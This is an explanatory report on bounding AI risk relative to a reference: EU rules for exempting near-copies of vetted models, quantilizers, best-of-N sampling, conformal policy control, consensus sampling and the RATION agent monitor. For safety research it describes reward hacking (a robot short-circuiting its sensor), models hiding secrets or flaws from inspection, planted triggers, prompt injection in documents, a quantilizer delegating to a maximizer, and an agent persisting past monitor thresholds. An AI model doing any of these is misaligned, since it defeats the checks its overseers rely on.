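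- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Chapter assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Older models can meet the first condition without having gone through the Chapter's assessment. The second condition would normally rule out a rival's closed model, because the developer can't see enough of it.

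The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- After going through the process of identifying risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On suitable quick benchmarks, its scores for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk are all equal to or lower than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
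- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The European Commission gives no figure for a negligible difference in scores. Because the condition covers all relevant scores, a developer can't offset a higher score on one benchmark with a lower score on another. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, but must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. So a model that scores slightly higher may still qualify, depending on how the developer judges the risk.

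A model that qualifies is exempt from several duties, most of which would let outsiders examine it.

| Duty | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| An updated report to the AI Office at least every six months, for a developer's most capable models | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
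| Publishing a summary of the report on the model | If the model qualifies |
| Publishing a summary of the developer's safety framework | If all the developer's models qualify |

The developer must still identify the model's risks and find them acceptable, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both models meet their conditions. If something later undermines the case for the model's safety, the developer must update the report.

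The reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. During that time, the developer's model may stay on the market without outside evaluation, even though the comparison that justified the exemption no longer holds. Its risks must still be acceptable under the general rule.

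### Can each model become the next reference?

Suppose outside experts evaluate model A, and model B qualifies by comparison with A. Model C is slightly more capable again, and would qualify by comparison with B but not with A. The European Commission does not expressly say whether the developer may use B as the reference for C.

An argument for allowing B as a reference is that its developer has found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, as the first condition for a reference requires. But that condition also mentions a "full" assessment, which B has not completed. The rule on losing a reference supports excluding B, because it requires developers to go back and complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. Under the Chapter, developers must also interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a long chain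 of models without outside evaluation would not serve that aim well.

If the Chapter does allow chains, it still limits them, because each model's risks must be acceptable under the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin, however closely the model resembles the last. The developer would have to stop if C's risks were unacceptable, even if C were only negligibly riskier than B. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and the exemption means no outside evaluator has to test it.

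The Commission could settle the question by requiring developers to compare each model with the last one that went through the full assessment, including outside evaluation. B and C would both have to qualify against A. C would fail, so it would need its own full assessment and could then become the new reference. The reference would still move, but only after a full assessment, so small differences could not build up through a chain of exempt models.

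### Objections and replies

One objection is that a fixed reference becomes less realistic every year. The Frontier Model Forum points out that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. An evaluator who wants a comparison group to use only the tools of 2023 may also find that some are no longer available, and volunteers can't forget what they have learned from newer models. The older the reference, the more the evaluator has to guess what people would do without modern AI.

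A developer could deal with this by changing the reference at announced intervals and publishing results against both the old and the new one. If the reference moved from 2023 tools with a 2% success rate to 2026 tools with a 3% rate, the one-percentage-point increase would remain on record. Comparing against the old reference would be no easier, but the developer would need to repeat that comparison only once per change.

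The more serious objection is that a fixed reference may require safeguards that no longer prevent harm. In the earlier example, the new model adds one percentage point of risk relative to the 2023 reference, but perfect safeguards on it would reduce attackers' success rate by only 0.1 points, from 3% to 2.9%.

The European Commission accepts this argument in the case of model theft. A model is exempt from the Chapter's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would generally gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. This exemption uses a moving, post-AI reference. It covers only security against theft and unauthorised access or release, so the developer must still take the Chapter's other safety measures.

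The argument is weaker when the comparison is likely to change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm an open model could cause later. It recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change to the model's training, design, tools or release method. A model that adds no risk over the reference today may add some after users connect it to better tools.

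Supporters of a fixed reference can also accept that one developer's safeguards might prevent little harm and still want the comparison. The full-point increase shows a government that attackers have become more successful since 2023, which the 0.1-point figure does not show. The government could then require safeguards from every developer at once, which might prevent harm that no company could prevent alone. This is consistent with Alaga and Chen's recommendation, since they ask developers to say which baseline they use and do not insist on the pre-AI one.

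A government could also help with a third objection, that a fixed standard puts careful developers at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that companies could keep to such standards without industry-wide or international rules. If a law held companies to the same reference, a careful company would lose less by following it, although developers outside the law's reach could still go ahead with weaker safeguards.

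A fixed reference also becomes less informative once most new models have passed it. If every leading model can replace the scarce specialist in Anthropic's threshold, the threshold no longer shows which of them is most dangerous. A developer choosing between two such models would need a higher threshold or a direct comparison.

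## The case for choosing among a trusted policy's own actions

Pre-AI and post-AI baselines both require someone to measure a new system's risk and compare it with the reference. Another approach builds the limit into how the system chooses actions. The designer starts with a reference policy whose harm people already tolerate, such as the way skilled workers do a job. The system pursues its goal using only actions that the policy might have taken, and it can't make any of them much more likely than they are under that policy, so nobody has to list the harmful actions in advance.

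### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, contrasts the quantilizer with a maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market would have no reason to avoid causing a crash if its score did not account for crashes.

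A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and works in four steps.

1. It starts from the reference policy, which gives every possible action a probability, for example how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It estimates how useful each action would be and ranks them from best to worst.
3. It goes down the ranking, adding up the reference probabilities, and stops when the total reaches q. It discards everything below that point.
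4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Suppose a person would take the most useful action 2% of the time and the next most useful 8% of the time. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps these two and takes them 20% and 80% of the time. A maximizer would take the top action every time, 50 times as often as the person. If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps only as much of its probability as fits. With q = 0.05, it keeps the first action's 2 percentage points and 3 of the second's 8, so it takes the two actions 40% and 60% of the time.

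At q = 1 the agent copies the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the reference might take.

### The guarantee

Write D(x) for the probability that the reference policy takes action x, and Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the reference. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the agent multiplies each by 1/q, so for every action

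Q(x) ≤ D(x) / q

This is a ratio bound, a limit on how many times likelier any single action can become. Now let c(x) be the harm that action x causes, with c(x) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference

With q = 0.1 the agent does at most 10 times the reference's expected harm, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. It therefore meets a ratio limit of k = 1/q for every kind of harm at once, and neither the agent nor its designer needs to know c.

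*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Say there are 1,000 apples and the agent picks at random from the ten that look best, so that q = 0.01. The agent picks the rotten apple 1 time in 10 if it is among those ten, and never otherwise. In general, if the reference takes harmful actions 1 time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes them at most 1 time in 10. With q = 0.001 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer gives any protection against those actions.

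The bound is relative, so the risk it allows depends on how often the reference itself causes harm. If the reference causes a catastrophe once in 10 million tasks, as in the example with two kinds of failure, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause one in every 100,000 tasks.

The condition that c is never negative also matters, because the guarantee limits harm, not harm minus benefit. Suppose every action has a side effect that the score leaves out, and that half of the reference's actions do 100 units of good this way while the other half do 100 units of harm. The average effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Average harm would then rise from 50 units to 100, which the bound allows, but the benefits that offset it would be gone. MIRI reports Taylor's related result that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected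 utility.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no other agent with the same ratio bound can have a higher expected score. The bound limits the probability of each action x to D(x)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the most useful action its maximum probability, then the next most useful, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

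A designer who knows nothing about the harm has to accept the ratio bound, because any rule that breaks it for even one action also breaks the guarantee for some possible pattern of harm. Suppose a rule takes some action 1 time in 5 and the reference takes it 1 time in 1,000. If only that action is harmful, the rule does 200 times as much harm as the reference.

This is why the agent must choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action x makes it 1/D(x) times more likely than it is under the reference. If the reference spreads its choices evenly over a million actions, the chosen action becomes a million times more likely, even if it is only moderately good rather than the best. In a 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey points out that many compromises between copying people and maximizing a score have this problem. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the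 two also tends to settle on one action, and that action could carry all the unknown harm.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains the value of randomness with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow for certain input orders. Shuffling the input first protects against someone who deliberately supplies a slow order. Errors in a score can do similar damage without any adversary, because an agent that searches for high scores tends to end up where the score is wrongly high. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. A maximizer would stay in the shower, while a quantilizing robot would find many ways to get a high reading and pick one at random.

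They proved a bound for a simplified version of this problem. Rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can stay in any state, and states with high true rewards are fairly common. If at most 0.1% of states give a false reward reading, the quantilizing agent loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step compared with the best possible agent. Under the same conditions, maximizers can lose nearly all the reward. The quantilizing agent picks uniformly at random among high-scoring states and has no human policy to copy, so its protection depends on false readings being rare among those states.

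Some kinds of randomness don't work. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and all others lead to a state with a false reading. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one would spend nearly all its time in the bad state, because almost every random action leads there too.

Having a quantilizer also discard the very highest-scoring actions can make sense if there is evidence that the score becomes less reliable near the top, since those actions would then be the most likely to exploit an error. If the designer knows nothing about where the harm lies, discarding them just lowers the score, because the harm could equally be in the actions that remain.

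### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models already use best-of-N sampling, which is similar to quantilization. The reference model produces N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. An answer x can be shown only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N × D(x). So best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model. Best-of-100 has the same ratio bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

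*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-N chooses an answer x. If no two answers have the same score, the probability is F^N − G^N, where F is the share of the reference's answers that score no higher than x and G is the share that score lower. If the reference gives its highest-scoring answer 1 time in 10,000, best-of-100 gives it with probability 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.00995, which is 99.5 times as often. Best-of-100 almost never chooses an equally rare answer with a middling score.

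The optimality theorem implies that a quantilizer does at least as well as best-of-N for the same ratio bound. When every answer is individually rare, best-of-100 picks an answer in the reference's top 1% about 63% of the time, while the 0.01-quantilizer always does. Best-of-100 beats a single answer from the reference about 99.0% of the time, and the quantilizer does so about 99.5% of the time.

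A developer can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one of the best ten at random. The ratio bound is still 100, because each draw has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, and 1,000 times 1/10 is 100. But the method takes ten times as much computing as best-of-100 for a fairly small gain in score.

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The other common way to keep a language model near a reference is to limit its KL divergence from it. For a new policy π and a reference D,

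KL(π ‖ D) = Σ π(x) × log( π(x) / D(x) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the policies are identical.

For a quantilizer this is easy to calculate. Unless an action straddles the cut-off, everything it keeps is exactly 1/q times likelier than before, so the divergence is log(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

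log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 3.6 nats for N = 100. The figure is lower than the quantilizer's because most of the answers that best-of-100 selects have become less than 100 times likelier.

Researchers had often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound and can be far too high. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when each answer is so rare that N draws seldom repeat one. Mroueh (2024) proved the upper bound under weaker assumptions, which don't require a finite number of possible answers, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

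When developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, they often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The training then aims to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ D)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing r(x) for the reward, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

D(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

This policy still chooses at random, but it favours actions with higher rewards. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an action's probability relative to the others by e² ≈ 7.4. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Capping the divergence instead of penalizing it gives a solution of the same form. Mroueh notes that best-of-N comes close to that solution when N is large and the rewards are bounded.

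A KL penalty limits how much more likely an action can become than under the reference policy only if rewards are bounded. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, no action can become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely. But Mroueh points out that most reward models have no upper limit by design. Because KL divergence is an average, it can also stay small while one very rare action becomes far more likely.

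The divergence limits how much the score can improve. If rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Mroueh proved that the expected gain is at most σ × √(2 × KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. For best-of-100, this limit is about 2.7σ. For a quantilizer, it is σ × √(2 × log(1/q)), so going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.0001 raises the limit by only 41% but multiplies the harm the agent might do by 100.

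### When quantilization helps

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than copying the reference or maximizing the score. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit reward, which is the score the agent receives, and the implicit reward, which is everything the score leaves out. He assumes only that the average implicit reward under the reference is no worse than some known loss h. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a possible mistake but shouldn't keep making it while demonstrating the task.

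The best choice then depends on how good or bad the hidden effects of a single action can be.

| Hidden effects of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harm may be unlimited, but benefits are limited | Quantilizing |
| Harm is limited, but benefits may be unlimited | Copying or maximizing, depending on the task |
| Both may be unlimited | Copying |

If harm is limited, a maximizer has a known worst case, which may be worth accepting for the highest score. If both harm and benefit may be unlimited, the reference could contain huge hidden harms offset by huge hidden benefits. Any departure from it could then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so no strategy other than the reference itself has a guarantee.

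In *When to use quantilization*, Carey asks which of these cases resembles real work. He thinks the last one fits a fully autonomous system with a general task, because its actions could have very large and complicated effects in either direction. For narrower tasks he gives four conditions under which quantilizing might be worthwhile:

- A result somewhat better than the human demonstrator's is good enough.
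- The score and the demonstrations together cover everything important.
- The system does not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer.
- The score rises steeply enough to justify moving away from the reference.

The second condition is hard to meet for tail events. People who have never faced a rare emergency can't demonstrate how to handle it, and a designer who has never thought of it won't account for it in the score.

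Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, maximizers exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better.

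Copying the demonstrations was a stronger competitor. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than copying on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where Carey's theorems gave quantilizing a guarantee. Carey notes that the agents had only samples of human play and learned only an approximation of the top fraction. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1% gave the agent only about four games to learn from.

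### Choosing q

The theorem for unlimited harm also helps choose q. If the score includes every benefit, the agent's expected true value is at least its expected score minus h/q. Suppose scores under the reference follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden harm h is 0.01 on the same scale.

| q | Expected score | Largest possible hidden harm (h/q) | Guaranteed value |
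|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best of these settings is q = 0.02. If h were 0.1, the guaranteed value at that setting would fall to −2.58, and q = 0.1 would be the best choice, with a guaranteed value of 0.75. So the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful but does need a decent estimate of how much harm the reference does on average. When a tail event accounts for most of that harm, ordinary records of the reference policy probably won't include it, and the designer will choose a q that is too small.

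### Obtaining the reference and paying for the limit

MIRI acknowledges that the results depend strongly on the choice of reference policy. If the reference is "what a skilled person would do", someone has to turn that into probabilities. Recorded behaviour is only a sample of what people do, so it provides little evidence about their rarest actions. A model trained to imitate people can assign a probability to every action, but the guarantee is then relative to the model, not the people. Suppose people take some harmful action once in a billion tries and the model takes it once in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on the model could take it as often as once in 10,000 tries, whereas one based on the people's true probabilities would take it at most once in 10 million.

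The guarantee also covers only a single choice, and ratios can multiply over a series of connected choices. Treating a whole plan as one action avoids this, but it makes the reference's probabilities harder to estimate. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N is practical, but it relies on the reference model being trustworthy.

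Sources disagree somewhat about whether a quantilizer might get around its limit by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI argues that it would avoid this if the reference policy made such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both can be right. If people would build a maximizer once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000, but the new agent's choices would have no ratio bound.

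The limit also reduces performance, because a quantilizer can't take an action that the reference never takes, however useful and harmless. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an AI system to find solutions that people would miss. A quantilizer can find very rare good ideas, but sampling them takes a lot of computing. If people would have an idea once in a million attempts, the quantilizer needs about a million samples to find it. To choose that idea reliably, it would also need a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a harmful action to become a million times more likely too.

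## The case for guarantees computed from reference data at deployment

The designer of a quantilizer has to choose q in advance, and a good choice depends on how much harm the reference policy does on average. Other methods calculate the safety margin at deployment, from recorded data or from the outputs of several models. Their forerunner is safe policy improvement, in which a developer replaces an old policy only if data show with high confidence that the new one is better. For example, if a new policy scores 3 points higher in a test and the developer can be 95% confident that the true difference is at least 1 point, the developer adopts it. If the lower limit were −1, the developer would keep the old policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests a recent version of this rule in more than 2,000 trials on synthetic data, where it wrongly replaced the old policy at most 5% of the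 time. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule repeatedly, so each driving policy that passes becomes the reference for the next. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a variant that keeps the old policy's probabilities for any action that appears too rarely in the data and changes only the others.

### How data from a safe policy set the margin

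Safe policy improvement in its basic form accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between a safe policy, whose failure rate the user already accepts, and an optimized policy, which should get better results but is untested. The user sets a risk tolerance α, for example that at most 5% of actions may fail. Records of the safe policy's actions then determine how far the system may move towards the optimized policy.

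The method limits each action's probability to β times what it is under the safe policy:

π(a) ∝ min( π_opt(a), β × π_safe(a) )

The method then rescales the results to add up to 1. A very small β caps every action, so the system behaves like the safe policy, while a very large β caps none, so it behaves like the optimized policy. As with a quantilizer, this gives a ratio bound (β divided by the total before rescaling), but here the data determine its size.

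To estimate the failure rate at a given β, the developer reweights the old records. If the system would take some action twice as often as the safe policy did, each record of that action counts twice. The developer can calculate these weights because it knows how likely each policy is to take each action.

If the developer estimates the failure rate at many values of β and chooses the largest that looks safe, the choice tends to fall on a value whose estimate is too low by chance. Conformal calibration, the statistical technique that Prinster and colleagues adapt, guards against this by adding an imaginary record with the worst possible loss. This record stands for the next case, whose outcome is not yet known. With 99 real records and a tolerance of 5%, the safe policy passes only if (failures + 1) / 100 is at most 5%, so at most four of the real records can be failures. When the policy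 changes, the imaginary record gets the largest weight that any action could have.

The search for β then has three steps.

1. Start with the smallest β, which gives the safe policy.
2. Reweight the records, add the imaginary one and calculate the average loss.
3. If the average is within α, try a larger β. At the first value that fails, stop and use the last one that passed.

Suppose the averages at four successive settings are 3%, 4%, 6% and 4.5%, and the tolerance is 5%. The search ends at the second setting, so it never reaches the fourth, whose average might be below 5% only by luck.

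Suppose the safe policy takes a cautious action 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time. In 1,000 records, the cautious action failed 10 times out of 900 and the bold one 20 times out of 100. The optimized policy would take the bold action 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, the calculation gives these results.

| Policy | Share of bold actions | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
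| Safe policy | 10% | 3.0% |
| Optimized policy | 90% | 18.1% |
| Permitted, with 1,000 records | 19.6% | 4.8% |
| Permitted, with 100 records in the same proportions | 13.7% | 3.7% |

With fewer records, the imaginary failure counts for more, so the system has to stay closer to the safe policy.

### What the conformal guarantee says

Prinster and colleagues prove that, if losses run from 0 to B,

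expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε measures how sensitive the choice of β is to the data, as the average proportional change in β when one record replaces another. If losses range from 0 to 1, α is 5%, and ε is 0.01, the expected loss is at most 5.95%. The guarantee is "finite-sample", meaning it holds for the number of records the developer actually has, not just as that number grows without limit.

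It depends on several assumptions:

- The safe policy's true expected loss is no more than α.
- The largest possible loss, B, is known and finite.
- The safe and optimized policies can take the same actions, though with different probabilities.
- The kinds of cases the system meets stay the same. If they change, the developer may have to recalibrate.
- The weights are exact. Calculating them exactly takes too much computing in practice, so Prinster and colleagues used approximations in their experiments.

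Because of the second assumption, the method needs a lot of data to cover tail events. In the earlier example of two kinds of failure, a catastrophe caused 1 million units of harm and the reference's expected harm was about 0.1 units per task. If the user allowed 0.2 units per task, the imaginary record alone would use up the whole tolerance with fewer than about 5 million real records, even if none of the real records contained any harm. Estimating tail losses from less data would require further assumptions about how those losses are distributed.

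The guarantee also holds only on average over the data sets that the developer might have collected. An unlucky data set can lead to a policy with an expected loss above the formula's limit. Safe policy improvement instead limits how often this happens, for example to 5% of data sets.

### Tests of conformal policy control

One experiment tested an extended version of the calibration step by itself, on medical answers written by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model had split the answers into claims, each with a confidence score, and the procedure chose a cutoff score for deleting claims. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept was at or below the target at every level tested. The procedure kept at least as many true claims as competing methods, and often many more.

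Prinster and colleagues used the full method in two other experiments. In the first, a learning program chose which records to study next from three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. They added artificial rules about which records were allowed, with a 20% tolerance for violations. The method kept violations at that level while prediction errors fell, and in some cases the final errors were smaller than those of the unrestricted program.

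In the second, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial task modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon breaking the rules. With the limit, the user could control this rate through α, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance that high makes sense when a failure wastes only one attempt. None of the experiments involved rare and severe harm, so they are little evidence of how the method would perform with the very small tolerances that such harm requires.

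### Consensus sampling

Conformal policy control needs records that show which actions failed, but some failures are practically impossible to detect by inspecting the output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or a security flaw in a long program. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose comparing several models instead. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm has four steps.

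1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to give that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

With three models and s = 2, if the models' probabilities of giving an answer are 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.0225 / 0.025, or 90%. If the third model has planted a secret in its answer, it might give that answer with probability 0.3, while the others would give it with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00003. The algorithm would then accept it about 1 time in 5,000. It would also rarely accept a brilliant answer that only one model could find.

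The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Write A(y) for the average of all k probabilities of answer y, and L(y) for the average of the s lowest. One round draws y with probability A(y) and accepts it with probability L(y) / A(y), so the chance that it outputs y is

A(y) × L(y) / A(y) = L(y)

The chance that a round outputs something harmful is therefore the sum of L(y) over all harmful answers. For any single answer, the s lowest probabilities average no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of s models. That is true in particular of the s models that are least likely to give a harmful answer overall. So the chance of harm in one round is at most the average risk of those s models. There are at most R rounds, and adding up their chances gives

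P(harmful output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The proof works for any definition of harm, and nobody has to identify the safe models. If two of three models give a harmful answer once in a million times and the third always does, the algorithm with R = 10 gives a harmful answer at most once in 100,000 times, compared with about a third of the time for picking a model at random.

### When the algorithm abstains

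Let Z be the sum of L(y) over all possible answers, which is the chance that a round accepts anything. The algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

If Z is 0.1, it abstains 35% of the time with 10 rounds and 0.5% of the time with 50. Extra rounds can also increase the risk, but because the mix of accepted answers is the same in every round, the risk never exceeds 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, or 10 times that average in this case.

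Z depends on how much the models' answers overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model does. But if there are at least s unsafe models, they can assign zero probability to every answer the safe models might give. The s lowest probabilities for those answers are then all zero, and the algorithm rejects them. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a majority of safe models to limit abstention, though not to limit risk.

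Even safe models may overlap very little, because two models can agree on all the facts and still almost never write the same paragraph. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the algorithm suits yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other short answers better than essays.

They tested consensus sampling on images that Janus-Pro-7B, an open model, generated from 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and it abstained for 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These rates are close to the 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% that the formula predicts if Z is about one half, as it should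 be when the two ordinary sources are the same model. The results therefore support the mathematics, but the test left out the main practical difficulty, which is that safe models from different developers would overlap much less. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could also have been as high as 12%.

The bound applies to one prompt at a time. Each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or two bits when R = 3, but repeated requests could reveal more. The method also can't protect against failures shared by several models, such as when a "jailbreak" prompt gets past all their safeguards. It works better against a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in only one model.

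### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a change called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. If all R rounds fail, the algorithm goes back to the rejected answers and keeps up to s of them, choosing those that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it drops the s lowest probabilities that the models gave it and adds up the rest, then returns the answer with the largest total. This is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking a good answer by giving it a very low probability.

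This adds a term to the bound:

P(harmful output) ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the fallback step returns something harmful. The paper argues that the new term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large. If Z is 0.1, R is 10 and ρ is 10%, the new term is 3.5%, compared with 0.001% for the first term when the safe models' risk is one in a million. If Z is itself one in a million, as it might be for long texts, the algorithm would need millions of rounds before the new term became small.

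The paper's simulations measured the "safe rate", the share of prompts for which a safe model produced the final answer. An abstention lowers this rate as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The share of prompts answered by unsafe models is therefore 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

| | Answered by a safe model | Answered by an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
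| Minority of unsafe models: original method | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Minority of unsafe models: new method | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude: original method | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude: new method | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method is far more useful, but it roughly doubled the share of answers that came from unsafe models. An unsafe model's answer may be harmless, so these figures are not rates of harm. Still, a user mainly worried about catastrophe would have reason to prefer the original method, since giving no answer is usually safer than giving a doubtful one.

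### Comparing without known answers

Some organisations have neither records of failures nor a set of models to compare. They can use MARIA, the framework from Chen and colleagues, which offers three kinds of comparison between a new system and the process it would replace. An evaluator can use any or all of them.

- Predictability: does each system give similar results when someone repeats a case, rewords it or changes the order of its parts?
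- Capability: how do the systems compare on standard tests, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers?
- Interaction: how do the systems do against each other in games with simple scoring rules, such as trying to change the other's stated beliefs?

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on the application-scoring process described earlier. They had the AI reviewer score every application ten times and gave it reworded and reordered versions. Human and AI reviewers were both consistent, but their scores differed systematically, and the AI was slightly more sensitive to wording. The AI agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Using it changed how often a third reviewer had to settle a disagreement, and there were signs that the new process might favour large suppliers.

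A difference between average AI and human scores makes the third-reviewer figure hard to interpret. Suppose a third reviewer steps in when scores differ by more than one point, and the AI scores 0.6 points lower than people on average. A human score of 3.8 and an AI score of 2.7 would trigger a third review, but the gap is only 0.5 points after correcting for the average difference. MARIA includes a later step for this correction, but the case study ended before it.

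The case study reported its findings mostly in words and did not calculate an overall change in risk. It also assumed that the AI would not bring new kinds of risk that overwhelmed existing safeguards. Yet it found that applicants could now hide instructions to the AI in their documents, which is a new kind of risk. MARIA can show an organisation where two processes differ, but it doesn't put a limit on the harm from those differences.

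### Past executions as a reference for agents

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents that use tools such as email and payment services. It focuses mainly on hidden instructions, which an attacker may plant in a web page or file to tell the agent to do something its user never asked for. Even if each action is permitted, the actions together may be harmful, as when an agent restarts a service so often that nobody can use it.

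RATION uses a language model to extract explicit limits from the user's request, such as a particular email recipient or a maximum payment. It derives other limits from records of how the agent carried out similar tasks when nobody was attacking it. For each category of task, these records determine which tools the agent may use. They also set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past executions, so about 5% of ordinary tasks would exceed it.

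A monitor that follows fixed rules then checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also raises that threshold by half, so a threshold of 8 calls becomes 12, then 18, then 27. The thresholds are therefore repeated checkpoints, and an agent that persists can go well beyond what past executions would suggest.

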